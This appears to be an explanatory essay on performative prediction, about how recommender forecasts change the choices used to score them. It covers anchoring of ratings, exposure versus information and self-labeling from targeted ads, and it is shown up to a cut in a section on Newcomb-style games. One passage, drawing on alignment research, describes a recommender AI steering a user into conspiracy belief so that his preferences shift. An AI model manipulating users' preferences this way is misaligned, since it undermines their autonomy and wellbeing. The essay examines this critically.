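# Performative prediction of choices: judging accuracy when a forecast changes what people choose

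## How a forecast of a choice can change the choice

A video service predicts that a subscriber will like a certain film and puts it first on the subscriber's home screen. The subscriber watches it, and the service counts a correct prediction. But the subscriber might have watched something else if the film had been forty places further down, and in that case the service helped cause the choice that it counts as evidence of its accuracy. Machine learning researchers call a prediction performative when using it changes the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), uses nearly the same example. Performative prediction matters to anyone judging a claim that a system knows what people want, because the evidence is usually a record of choices that the system influenced.

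### How recommender systems use forecasts and score them

A choice forecast is a prediction of what a particular person will pick, click, watch, buy or rate highly. A recommender system is software that makes many such forecasts and uses them to rank items for each person. Netflix, for example, says its system estimates how likely a member is to enjoy a title from the member's viewing history and ratings and from the behaviour of other members with similar tastes.

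On social media, the forecast covers several possible actions at once. The network X, formerly Twitter, released the code behind its For You feed on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*. X says its software first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from the rest of the network. A neural network based on Grok, the language model of X's parent company, then predicts the probabilities that the user will engage with each post in different ways. The software combines these probabilities into a weighted score, which determines the post's place in the feed. Twitter's older formula also multiplied a learned probability for each kind of action by a weight, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The company chooses the weights based on which actions it wants more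 of, so a post's place in the feed reflects both a forecast of the user's behavior and the company's preferences.

Nobody can tell from the ranking formula alone how much the ranking changes behaviour. Twitter's code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by a factor of two to four, but the Knight First Amendment Institute warns against concluding that those posts reached two to four times as many people. Score affects reach through a feedback loop between users and software, so the real gain could be smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold. Only the company could know, provided it had run an experiment to measure the gain.

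Carlos Gomez-Uribe of Netflix, quoted in RTInsights' *How Machine Learning Fuels Your Netflix Addiction*, said that members are more likely to play a title the closer it is to the start of its row. One explanation is that the ranking software puts titles first that members would have liked anyway. Another is that members play a title because it comes first. Presumably both are true. Separating the two effects takes extra work, such as the research reported in Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?*, which modelled the effect of the recommendations separately from the value of the titles.

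The usual way of scoring a recommender makes no such separation. Companies log what the software displayed and what the person did next. According to RTInsights, Netflix's data include where on the screen a member found a video and which recommendations the member passed over. In a typical test, engineers train a model on the older part of the log and compare its forecasts for the newer part with what people did. They may count how often the person chose something near the top of the model's list. Or they may check calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, members should have watched about 30 percent of the films to which the model gave a 30 percent chance. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, treats calibration as the basic requirement for a valid probabilistic forecast.

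A score based on logged choices can miss the effect of the model's own forecasts. Suppose that each subscriber in a certain group would watch a documentary with a probability of 10 percent if the service left it in the middle of the catalogue, and 40 percent if the service put it first on the home screen. A model that forecasts 40 percent and puts the documentary first will look perfectly calibrated. A second model that forecasts 10 percent is right about what these subscribers would do without the promotion, but it will look badly wrong to an engineer who scores it on the first model's log. More data of the same sort won't help, because the log doesn't record what the same subscribers would have done without the promotion.

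Logs also contain little data on whatever the model ranked low. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on performative prediction, describes a parallel in banking, where a lender that uses a model to decide on applications may have repayment data only for the people it approved. Similarly, a film that the service ranked low a year ago has few views because few users were shown it, which can look like a lack of interest.

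### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

A self-fulfilling forecast makes its own outcome more likely. Recommendations and some price forecasts tend to be self-fulfilling. In *Introduction to Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024) give the example of automated house-price estimates, which set expectations that affect what buyers pay.

A self-defeating forecast, which much of the literature calls self-negating, makes its own outcome less likely. The standard example is traffic. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, imagine a crowd driving home from a concert. An accident partly blocks the main road, a navigation system predicts that a small country road will be faster, and so many drivers take the country road that it jams. The forecast might have been right if only one driver had acted on it, but it failed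 because a great many did.

Whether a forecast helps bring about the predicted outcome or prevent it depends much more on what people do with the forecast than on what it is about. Fybish and Susnjak give two examples from hospitals. One kind of model estimates the risk that a discharged patient will soon be back. A high estimate triggers follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital, so the forecast turns out wrong. Another kind estimates the risk that a patient will die. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies, so the forecast turns out right. A hospital that compared the two models only by their hit rates would be inclined to trust the second one more, even though some of its correct forecasts were of deaths that treatment might have prevented.

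Accuracy can therefore mislead in both directions. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) describes this as a problem for testing theories, because people's belief in a prediction can make a false one come true or a correct one fail. Kim and Perdomo make a similar point about policy in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022), calling accuracy "a paradoxical notion" once predictions determine interventions and interventions influence outcomes. For example, some school districts in the United States predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that they can help them. If a district does this well, many of its forecasts will turn out wrong because of the help it gave, and those errors should not count against the programme.

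Palacio-Vera also offers an explanation of why forecasts have opposite effects on traffic and bank runs. In some situations, people benefit from doing the opposite of what they expect others to do. Drivers choosing a road are one example, so a forecast that a road will be busy sends them to other roads. In other situations, people benefit from doing the same as everyone else, so depositors who hear a forecast that a bank may fail join the queue to withdraw their money.

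This account only partly explains how recommendations change choices. A viewer may pick a film because it seems popular, but a ranking can also influence a viewer who gives no thought to other people, has never seen a forecast, and just plays the film at the top of the screen. The viewer doesn't need to be manipulating the system either. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss borrowers who deliberately rearrange their finances to get a better credit score, and they point out that performative effects also arise without such manipulation.

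In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished between private and public forecasts. A private forecast is one that somebody records but neither shows to anyone nor acts on. It can't change what happens, so its hits and misses are ordinary evidence about the forecaster's skill. For recommender systems, a public forecast is one that either reaches the person whose choice it predicts or determines what that person sees. The number that a recommender computes for a film is public, even though it never leaves the company's servers, because it sets the film's place on the screen.

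### From economic forecasting to machine learning

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. He held that any forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that changed the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that he saw this as a problem for predictions about society in general, in contrast to predictions of natural events. The sociologist Robert K. Merton drew the same contrast in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), observing that predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. He described an invented bank that is solvent until a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money, after which it fails. Anyone who spread the rumour can then cite the collapse as proof that they were right. Merton's main example was racial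 discrimination. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that Black workers broke strikes, and the exclusion left many of those workers with few jobs open to them except strikers' jobs. As evidence that exclusion led to strikebreaking, Merton pointed out that Black workers had virtually disappeared as strikebreakers in industries where unions had since admitted them.

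In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern by proving that, under a continuity condition, some public forecast will still come true after it is published. The idea later appeared under other names. Michael Biggs's *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists "bootstrapped induction", Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" and a version of "performativity" among them. The last term comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance such as "I apologize" does something instead of describing something. Machine learning took up the idea later. Its standard theory assumed that data come from a fixed process that a model's predictions can't affect. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which founded the field, dropped this assumption but kept most of the rest of the theory. It introduced a distribution map, the rule that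 specifies which data result from releasing a given forecasting model, so that researchers could ask how well a model does on the data its own release produces. Fybish and Susnjak's review, based mostly on searches in May 2025, included 84 works.

Morgenstern was thinking of one prominent forecast for a whole economy, which people read and discussed. A recommender system makes a separate forecast for each person and each item. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that these individual predictions change behaviour, and that the effect on the population is the sum of their effects. This influence is easier to overlook when checking a claim of accuracy, because a film moving up six places on one person's screen is less visible than a published growth forecast.

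### What an assessor needs to find out

Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires the belief to be false at the start. He stipulates that the bank in his example was sound, so its later failure gives no reason to call the rumour accurate. Recommendations are rarely so clear-cut, because the subscriber who watched the film may have been looking for it anyway. The forecast may have been right about the subscriber's taste and also have made the viewing more likely. Machine learning papers use the term "self-fulfilling" more loosely, to include such forecasts.

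Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to forecast well. Learning means fitting behaviour as it is, and steering means moving behaviour to where it is easier to forecast. A service can do both at once, and its logs alone may not be enough to tell how much each contributes. Perdomo points out that a model can influence outcomes so that they look like draws from its own predictions. An observer with only those data might conclude that the model predicts very well and has no influence.

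An assessor therefore wants to know how much an accurate forecast shows about what people would want without it. The natural comparison is with the uninfluenced choice, meaning what the person would have chosen if nobody had shown or acted on this forecast.

The assessor first defines the comparison, since "without the forecast" can mean several things. The next steps are to trace how the forecast could have influenced the person and to work out what accuracy after release could prove even in principle, allowing for any retraining on choices the system had already influenced. The assessor then measures how strongly the forecast changes choices and tests the system on choices the forecast could not have affected. Finally, the assessor checks what the system's training rewards, because rewarding a system when people become more predictable can make it accurate for reasons that have little to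 do with how well it models them.

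## Decide what the forecast should be compared with

An assessor can't test the claim that a system knows what people independently want without first defining "independently". People's choices are still influenced when a forecast is removed. If a music service takes a recommended mix off the top of the home screen, whatever replaces it also affects what people choose. A forecast may look right under one comparison and wrong under another, so an assessor who picks the comparison after seeing the results can get almost any answer.

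Suppose that Ana listens mostly to folk. A music service forecasts that she will play an electronic mix this evening and puts the mix first on her home screen. She plays it, and she plays more electronic music in the following weeks. The log counts a correct forecast, but other comparisons might come out like this:

| Comparison | What Ana does or says | Did the service know what she wanted? |
|---|---|---|
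| Her choice with no forecast | She searches for a folk album | No |
| Her choice from a random or popularity-based display | She skips the mix in a random list, but plays a famous dance track at the top of the chart | No for the random list, partly for the chart |
| What she said beforehand | Electronic music isn't really for her, though she would try it | Mostly no |
| Her rating after listening | Four stars out of five | Yes |
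| What she endorses on reflection | She enjoys the music but wishes she didn't, because it keeps her up at night | Not in the sense she cares about |

### What each comparison captures and misses

The natural comparison for a claim that Ana would have played the mix anyway is what she would have chosen without a forecast. That could mean without this evening's forecast, or without ever having used the service. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) describes a proposal of the second kind, in which a recommender works from the preferences a user would have had without ever interacting with it. For Ana, this would also remove the effects of years of earlier recommendations, perhaps including the ones that led her to folk, so withholding only this evening's forecast is better for judging that forecast. Both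 comparisons miss music that Ana would love but would never think to search for.

A company can actually run a random display, and the forecast then has no effect on what Ana sees. But a random list from a large catalogue would be mostly music she has never heard of, and few people choose music that way. A 2022 proposal would penalise recommenders for shifting users' preferences unnaturally, and it used the shifts that random lists would produce as its standard for what is natural. Ashton and Franklin call the reasoning promising but the execution lacking. A popularity-based display is more like ordinary life, but it reflects other people's choices, some of which the service may have steered.

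A forecast that the service hadn't yet used can't have influenced what Ana said beforehand. But people may report their preferences inaccurately, and the wording of a question can affect the answer. Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, recruited 110 people who knew relatively little electronic music. Before hearing any of the study's music, the participants gave a median score of 4 out of 5 for their openness to the genre. Yet among the 66 whose listening logs the researchers could collect, more than half devoted less than 15 percent of their listening to it. Being open to a genre is different from choosing it, so an assessor has to ask about whichever one the forecast concerned. People can also predict their own ratings in advance, which provides a benchmark for the system's forecast.

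A rating given after the experience reflects how much Ana enjoyed the mix, which she couldn't know when she pressed play. Ratings and choices can move in opposite directions. In a study of 1,064 users of a book recommendation app, Alves found that steering people to genres outside their usual preferences led them to add more such books to their reading lists. But the steering could also make the recommendations seem less relevant, with lower satisfaction and less intention to use the app again, which a log of additions would not have shown.

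A rating is weaker evidence because people give it after the forecast has influenced them. The legal scholar Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, discusses this problem for nudges, which are changes in presentation that steer people without removing any options. He imagines a woman named Mary whose default health plan is a cheap one with limited coverage. She likes it and has no interest in switching. In a parallel world, her default is an expensive plan with fuller coverage, and she likes it just as much. Her approval can't show which plan was better for her. If she disliked her plan, though, the nudge would have failed by her own judgement. Likewise, a low rating from Ana would count heavily against a forecast that she would enjoy the mix, while a high one is weaker evidence that the service picked the right music for her.

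Reflection covers cases in which people neither choose nor enjoy what they want for themselves. One of Sunstein's examples is a smoker who wishes he had never started. Such wishes rarely appear in logs, and surveys about them are easy to bias. Sunstein surveyed about 200 people, and 70 percent agreed that they had some issue of self-control. In a reply to Sunstein, *Better off, as judged by themselves*, the economist Sugden (2017) pointed out that the question began "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. He suggested looking at how many people use tools to restrain themselves, such as buttons that lock gamblers out of their accounts. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, people used the button to lock about 3,000 accounts a week. That figure records what people did, but it can't be compared with the 70 percent because the survey asked about self-control in any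 area of life.

The claim being tested should determine which of these comparisons to use. If a company says its system knows what listeners love, the claim has to be tested against listeners' ratings or their judgments on reflection, because a record of plays doesn't test it. A company that says its system predicts what listeners would have played anyway needs to compare the forecast with what they play when no forecast is shown, and to state what would have appeared on the screen instead.

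### When there may be no earlier preference to know

A deeper objection is that Ana may have had no preference about electronic music until she saw the mix. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often form their preferences while choosing or answering a question.

The best-known evidence comes from a Las Vegas casino, where Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. People chose the two bets about equally often. They then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 percent put a higher price on the long shot. Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they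 could win and adjust too little for the odds, which count for more when people choose. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments to discredit this finding as applied to economics, but found the same reversals.

If people have no ranking until somebody asks for one, no recommender could have learned it in advance. Lichtenstein and Slovic later edited a book, also called *The Construction of Preference*. According to the publisher's description, they ask whether people must sometimes construct preferences "on the spot, using whatever cues are available". A recommendation at the top of the screen is one such cue.

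The objection is stronger for some choices than for others. Slovic has in mind choices among important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar options, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. Preference reversals also disappeared in some market experiments that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. When Ana picks between two folk albums she has played for years, she probably draws on fairly settled preferences. She is less likely to have such preferences in an unfamiliar genre, so the objection is most serious when a system steers people towards something new.

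One reply is that "independent" need only mean independent of this forecast. Even if Ana formed her preference in the moment, she would still have done something without the mix, and an assessor can try to find out what. The comparison is then still possible, but passing the test shows only that a system can predict what Ana would pick from a particular screen, which is less than discovering a taste she already had.

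This reply fails when every way of asking shapes the answer. No forecast influenced the gamblers in Las Vegas, yet they ranked the same bets in one order when choosing and in the opposite order when naming prices, so requiring an answer independent of the forecast doesn't rule out either ranking. Sunstein's example of a patient named Thomas has the same problem. Thomas has an operation if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing it, and declines if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it. Either way, he thinks he chose well. Sunstein suggests asking directly about people's welfare, or looking at what informed and active choosers typically select. Sugden objects that Thomas's judgement depends on how the doctor presents the options, so it can't settle how the doctor should present them. Thomas's contentment may not even last, because on the way to the operating theatre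 he might read a website with the opposite emphasis and regret his decision.

An assessor can specify the method of asking in the comparison, for example by comparing the forecast with what Ana would have played from last week's home screen. That comparison has an answer even if there is no single answer to what she wanted. When two reasonable methods give different results, reporting both is more honest than calling one of them her true preference.

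### Changed choices, discovered tastes and created tastes

Ana's log shows more electronic music than it did a month ago. Her taste may not have changed, and she may just be playing whatever is at the top of the screen. She may have discovered that she likes electronic music, and would have liked it years ago if anyone had played it to her. Or weeks of exposure may have given her a new taste. The log looks the same in all three cases, but whether the service knew her taste depends on which one is true. If she discovered the taste, the service may have been right about something she didn't know herself, but if the service created it, the service couldn't have known it when it made the forecast because it didn't exist yet.

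Sugden warns against treating every changed choice as a changed preference. In his view, a nudge changes the situation in which a person's existing preferences operate. One way to check is to stop steering Ana's choices and see what she listens to over time. If her taste hasn't changed, she should return to folk, although habit could keep her listening to electronic music for a while.

In a six-week study by Liang and Willemsen (2022), *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, 251 people completed all four sessions, exploring an unfamiliar genre they had picked. The researchers randomly gave each person a first playlist that was either close to their existing taste or more typical of the genre. In later sessions, participants adjusted the mix with a slider. Those who had started with the more typical playlist initially set the slider further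 from their old taste, but this effect faded in later sessions. Judging by this result, the first playlist seems to have changed people's choices without changing their taste.

Yet the participants' most-played tracks on Spotify had moved slightly towards the chosen genre by the end. Liang and Willemsen say they can't tell whether their tool or something else caused the shift. Some of it may just reflect the playlists they had asked people to play. The shift was larger among people who had started with the more typical playlist, which is better evidence of an effect because they were randomly assigned to it. But it doesn't show whether those people had discovered a taste they already had or acquired a new one.

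Porcaro and colleagues allowed more time for any effect to wear off. Their participants heard 20 three-minute mixes of electronic music over four weeks, then had four weeks without any. The share who scored at least 3 out of 5 for openness rose from 73 to 86 percent in the group that heard more varied mixes, and from 76 to 82 percent in the other group. A change that lasts a month after exposure is unlikely to be due to what was on the screen that day. But both groups heard electronic music, so the study can't show what would have happened without it, and answering the same questionnaire six times may also have affected the scores. Participants tended to rate familiar-sounding sessions higher, which could be because repetition makes people like music or because people are better at recognising what they already like.

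A more decisive experiment would randomly assign similar listeners to different genres for several weeks, then let them all sample every genre. If exposure mainly helps people discover tastes they already have, the effect of the first genre should wear off as they hear the others, but if it creates tastes, they should keep favouring the genre they were assigned.

### How the pattern of exposure affects discovery

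Sampling everything matters because people can hear a great deal of music and still not learn what they like. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, set out a mathematical model of this problem. A consumer has fixed tastes but doesn't know them, and a provider decides which goods she experiences together. With two genres, her enjoyment of a playlist is

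u = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε

where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of each genre in the playlist, β₁ and β₂ are how much she truly likes each, α is a baseline that she knows, and ε is random noise. She estimates β₁ and β₂ from all her past experiences by least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to data. After each playlist, she compares her enjoyment with what she expected. She then revises her estimates in proportion to the surprise, and the genres she has heard together in the past determine how she divides the revision between them.

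Suppose that electronic music and folk each have a true value of 1 to Ana, but she rates electronic music at 0.9 and folk at 1.2. Della Lena and colleagues use these values in an illustration. She expects a playlist with two parts electronic music to one part folk to give her 2 × 0.9 + 1.2 = 3.0, and its true value is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. On average, the playlist is as good as she expected, so she has no reason to revise either estimate. If she heard only electronic music, she would enjoy it more than she expected and start to correct her estimate of it.

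Mixed playlists can also make a mistake worse. If the playlist contains a little more electronic music than in the example, Ana enjoys it more than she expected but may not know which genre is the reason. Depending on the mixes she has heard before, she may raise her estimates of both genres, including folk, which she already overrates.

In the long run, Ana's estimates approach her true tastes only if her experiences keep adding information about every genre and every combination of genres. Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix must grow without limit. The matrix records how often each genre has appeared and how often each pair has appeared together, and its smallest eigenvalue measures the information about whatever her experience reveals least well. The condition fails if the service permanently drops a genre. Learning is fastest when she hears each genre alone and equally often.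 The expected total squared error of her estimates is then σ²n²/t, where σ² is the variance of the noise, n is the number of genres and t is the number of experiences. With twice as many genres, she needs four times as many experiences to reach the same total error.

A provider can affect how fast people learn their own tastes without knowing those tastes. Learning is slowest when the provider repeats the combinations that already dominate a person's history, which Della Lena and colleagues call popularity-biased exposure and liken to Netflix's Top 10 lists. Offering combinations that break up the usual pairings speeds learning up. A popularity-based display is therefore a doubtful guide to what Ana would want if she knew her own tastes, because she may learn least about them from it.

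In this model, the uninfluenced choice also has a limit as a standard of comparison. If Ana never hears electronic music on its own, a forecast that she will choose folk may be right whether or not the service acts on it, but she would be choosing folk because she mistakenly believes she enjoys it more.

Della Lena and colleagues assume that tastes are fixed, so their model can't show whether exposure also creates them. They apply it to box-office data for 680 films, but only to illustrate the mechanism. They show that people with fixed tastes can give shifting and inconsistent evaluations while still learning, so inconsistency alone doesn't prove that there was no underlying preference. Learning seems a less convincing explanation for the casino bets, where people ranked the same two bets in opposite orders even though the odds and payoffs were stated.

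### Preferences about one's own preferences

Even if an assessor could prove that the service had created Ana's taste, it would be unclear whether to hold that against the service, because she might be delighted with the change. Ashton and Franklin argue that causal analysis alone can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, and that doing so requires knowledge of people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences. Someone may like a film but wish they didn't, or dislike exercise but wish they enjoyed it. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would prefer to like them, and so would benefit from a recommender that gradually changed this. The same change might be unwelcome to someone content to dislike mushrooms.

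People also care about how their preferences change. Ashton and Franklin contrast self-development, which people generally approve of, with manipulation, which happens without their permission. They suggest that a recommender that can predict its effect on a user's preferences could ask for consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. Their paper makes a short argument without experiments, and no current log contains the information they want.

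Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a reason to think such information is necessary. In their example, Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, but would always want to see them if exposure turned him into a believer. This influence looks wrong. If Bob instead came to love classical music, the influence could look desirable. The numbers and mathematical structure are the same in both cases, so an assessor can't use them to tell the cases apart.

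Meta-preferences can also depend on when they are measured. Bob would dread becoming a conspiracy theorist before his conversion, but afterwards he might be glad that he had seen the truth. Ashton and Franklin think that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they accept that an experience such as chronic illness can change them and that a recommender could try to do so. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve. Each either allowed influence that the person might not want or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable option.

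An assessor can at least ask Ana, before the service starts steering her choices, whether she would like her taste to broaden and what kinds of influence she would accept. If she had asked for help learning to like electronic music, the change would be a success for the service. Her later plays still wouldn't show that the service's initial estimate of her taste was correct.

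## List the ways a forecast can move the person

Suppose the assessor has chosen to compare what Ana played this evening with what she would have played if the service hadn't forecast that she would play the electronic mix. The assessor then needs to find every way the forecast could have affected her. Because of the forecast, the service might have moved the mix up her screen, put "94 percent match" beside the title, or added a note that it picked the mix for adventurous listeners like her. These routes leave different signs, and if a test blocks only one, the others may still affect her.

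### Seeing the item and learning from the recommendation

A forecast can move people through exposure, because it determines which few items out of thousands they see, and they can't choose something that never comes to mind. It can also move them by giving them information. If Ana thinks the service usually gets her taste right, its recommendation of the mix gives her a reason to expect it to be good. Either way she plays the mix and the forecast is correct, so separating the two routes requires an experiment in which people see some items without learning that the system recommends them.

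*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports such an experiment on MovieLens, a noncommercial website that predicts how its users will rate films but doesn't stream them. For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and went down the list three at a time, randomly assigning one film from each trio to a control group, one to an exposure group and one to a recommendation group. The site did not promote the control films. Films in the exposure group could appear in a survey that showed only the title and poster and asked what rating the user expected to give. Films in the recommendation group could appear in the survey and also among the eight "top picks" on the home page, with their predicted ratings. The analysis covered 1,006 users over about six months in 2021.

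The clearest results come from the trios in which at least one film had appeared in a survey or among the top picks. Users watched 1.2 percent of the control films in these trios. Exposure added 0.2 percentage points and recommendation a further 1.8, bringing the share watched to 3.2 percent. Users watched films in the recommendation group almost three times as often as films that the system had rated about as highly but held back. By this estimate, more than 60 percent of the viewings in the recommendation group would not have happened during the study without the survey and the top picks, yet every viewing in the group would appear in a log as a successful recommendation.

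The split between exposure and information is less certain. The figures above count a film as watched only if the user gave a viewing date during the study or had earlier marked the film as unwatched. If every new rating counts as a viewing, exposure adds 1.1 points and recommendation 1.3, probably because the survey reminded people to rate films they had seen years before. A poster in a questionnaire is also weaker exposure than a place on the home page, where people go to look for a film, so some of the 1.8 points may come from better exposure instead of information.

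The evidence that recommendations inform people is mixed. Users opened the details page for 1.2 percent of control films. Recommending a film raised that rate by 4.5 percentage points, while including it in the survey made no difference. But on average, users' expected rating for a film and their certainty about that rating were the same before and after the recommendation. Only users who had been unsure about a film became more certain, and their expected ratings moved closer to the site's prediction.

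Even these changes were small. Among the least certain users, the gap between their expected rating and the site's prediction shrank by about a twentieth of a star. Elsewhere in the data, a user who expected to like a film one star more was about one percentage point more likely to watch it. At that rate, the measured change in expectations would explain only a tiny part of the extra viewing. Aridor and colleagues note that their test probably understates the effect, because users who were quickly persuaded by a recommendation had watched the film before the next survey and so dropped out of the comparison. Still, the evidence that information helps explain the extra viewing comes more from users looking films up than from any large change in their expectations.

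Information can also improve a choice. A user who decides to see a recommended film after watching its trailer has been influenced, but also knows more than before. The influence counts only against a claim that the user would have watched the film anyway. One recommended film may also affect later choices among films the site never recommended, because watching a film made users more certain about similar ones.

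The sign of exposure is that people choose items much less often when the system withholds those items, even though it rates them just as highly. The sign of information is that people look an item up or change their expectations of it, mainly when they were unsure beforehand. Few companies are likely to have recorded those expectations. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) describes a way to collect them before people choose, designed for any online platform with a recommender system.

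### Seeing a predicted score

A predicted score can affect how a person rates something as well as whether they try it. Psychologists call this effect on ratings anchoring, where people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. Cosley, Lam and colleagues, in *Is seeing believing?* (2003), tested for it by asking MovieLens users to re-rate films. Users who saw no prediction mostly repeated their earlier rating. When the site showed a false prediction one point above or below that rating, users tended to move towards it. Some switched from a negative rating to a positive one or the reverse, according to innovations-report's *Good ratings gone bad*. Users rating a film for the first time also tended towards the prediction, whether or not the researchers had skewed it.

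Those users may have seen the films long before and relied on the number because they no longer remembered them well. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011) ruled this out in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* by collecting ratings right after people had watched something. In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a situation comedy. The researchers gave some of them a made-up forecast, supposedly from a recommender system, that they would rate it 1.5 stars out of 5, and gave others a made-up forecast of 4.5 stars. Among people who got the forecast before the episode, the average rating was 2.78 stars after the low forecast and 3.48 after the high one. People who got no forecast gave an average of 3.22.

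The gap was nearly as large, 2.88 against 3.43, when people heard the number only after the episode. By then it was too late to change how much they had enjoyed watching, so the number more likely changed how they turned their impression into a rating. This is a problem for an assessor who compares forecasts with ratings, because a rating can move towards the forecast without any change in what the person liked.

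The researchers told other participants that the system was at an early stage and its forecast was tentative. The gap in ratings between high and low forecasts then shrank from 0.70 stars to 0.25, and they concluded that a forecast's effect depends on how reliable people think the system is. That is plausible, but with only about 30 people in each group, chance could explain the difference between the two gaps.

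The other two experiments used a real recommender. In one, 197 people watched a television programme. Most of them first saw a forecast, which was either genuine or 1.5 stars too high or too low. On average, people who saw an inflated forecast rated the programme 0.40 stars above the system's real prediction, and people who saw a deflated one rated it 0.12 stars below. In the other experiment, 61 people rated jokes shown with forecasts that the researchers had shifted by up to 1.5 stars. Ratings shifted by about 0.35 stars for each star of distortion. The journal version, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), describes the effect as continuous and linear.

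The joke experiment gives a rough idea of how much anchoring can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. If people see a forecast that is one star too high before rating, their ratings rise by about 0.35 stars, so the forecast looks only about 0.65 stars too high. This effect matters most for a system that consistently guesses too high or too low.

Showing an undistorted forecast did much less for accuracy. The averages and standard deviations that Adomavicius and colleagues report imply a typical error for jokes of 0.99 stars when people saw the forecast and 1.07 when they didn't. For television programmes, the error was 0.97 with the forecast and 0.95 without it. On these figures, anchoring alone would not make a poor forecaster of ratings look good.

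The same team later looked for a display that would avoid this bias. In *Reducing Recommender System Biases* (2019), they tested seven designs, moving forecasts for jokes up or down by one star. The gap between ratings after inflated and deflated forecasts ranged from 0.45 stars for a simple two-way display to 0.80 for an exact number. Graphical displays produced less bias than numerical ones, but no design removed it completely. The effect was stronger when people rated jokes in the same format as the forecast, which again suggests that part of the effect is on how people use the scale. That can't be the whole explanation, because displayed recommendations also affect how much people are willing to pay, according to a talk abstract, ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*.

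An assessor can detect anchoring by hiding the score and changing nothing else on the screen. If the score was pulling ratings towards it, the ratings should change. When people in the 2019 study rated some jokes without seeing a forecast, their average rating was within 0.005 stars of the system's average prediction. A company that wants ratings it can trust could at least remove the prediction from the page where people enter them.

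### Being told what kind of person one is

Some forecasts are more about the person than the item. In a study described in The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too*, people who had donated were more likely to donate again if somebody called them charitable. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) asked in *An Audience of One* whether a targeted ad can act as a label in the same way. An ad chosen using someone's browsing history implies that a company has decided what sort of person they are.

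In one experiment, people felt more environmentally conscious after receiving an ad for a "green" product, but only if they knew the ad was based on their browsing history, according to Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself*. Across four studies, Summers and colleagues found that this change in how people saw themselves affected both their intention to buy the product and other behaviour that fitted the label the ad implied. The effect appeared only when the label was plausibly connected to something the person had done, and ads aimed at people's demographic group didn't produce it.

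The researchers led people to believe the ads were matched to their behaviour, but they weren't, so accurate targeting can't have caused the change. In remarks quoted in Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Can Behavioural Targeting Affect How We Think About Ourselves?*, the researchers said they expected stronger effects from real ads with more accurate targeting. But they also said that people who don't know an ad is targeted probably won't take it as a reflection of themselves, and according to the magazine, real ads seldom come with an explanation of how they are targeted. The effect outside the laboratory could therefore be larger or smaller.

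This route is easy to miss because it can affect choices that the system never forecast. If the service tells Ana that she is an adventurous listener, she may go looking for electronic music on her own. Taking the mix off this evening's screen wouldn't undo that, so a comparison between evenings with and without the mix would underestimate the influence. The sign is that people start to describe themselves in the system's terms, and then choose matching things where the system recommends nothing.

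### Knowing that a system has predicted the choice

A forecast might affect people even if they never learn what it is. Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, with 1,305 participants in four studies. Most played a game based on Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment from decision theory.

In the game, a player can take both Box A and Box B (two-boxing) or only Box B (one-boxing). Box A always contains $1. Before the player chooses, an AI system has supposedly predicted the choice. Box B contains $3 if the system predicted one-boxing and nothing if it predicted two-boxing. The player doesn't know the prediction and can't change what is in Box B.

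A player can reason that the contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more. Philosophers call this causal reasoning. A player using evidential reasoning considers that, if the AI predicts people well, those who take only Box B will usually find $3 in it, while those who take both will usually find it empty. This can lead someone to give up a certain dollar.

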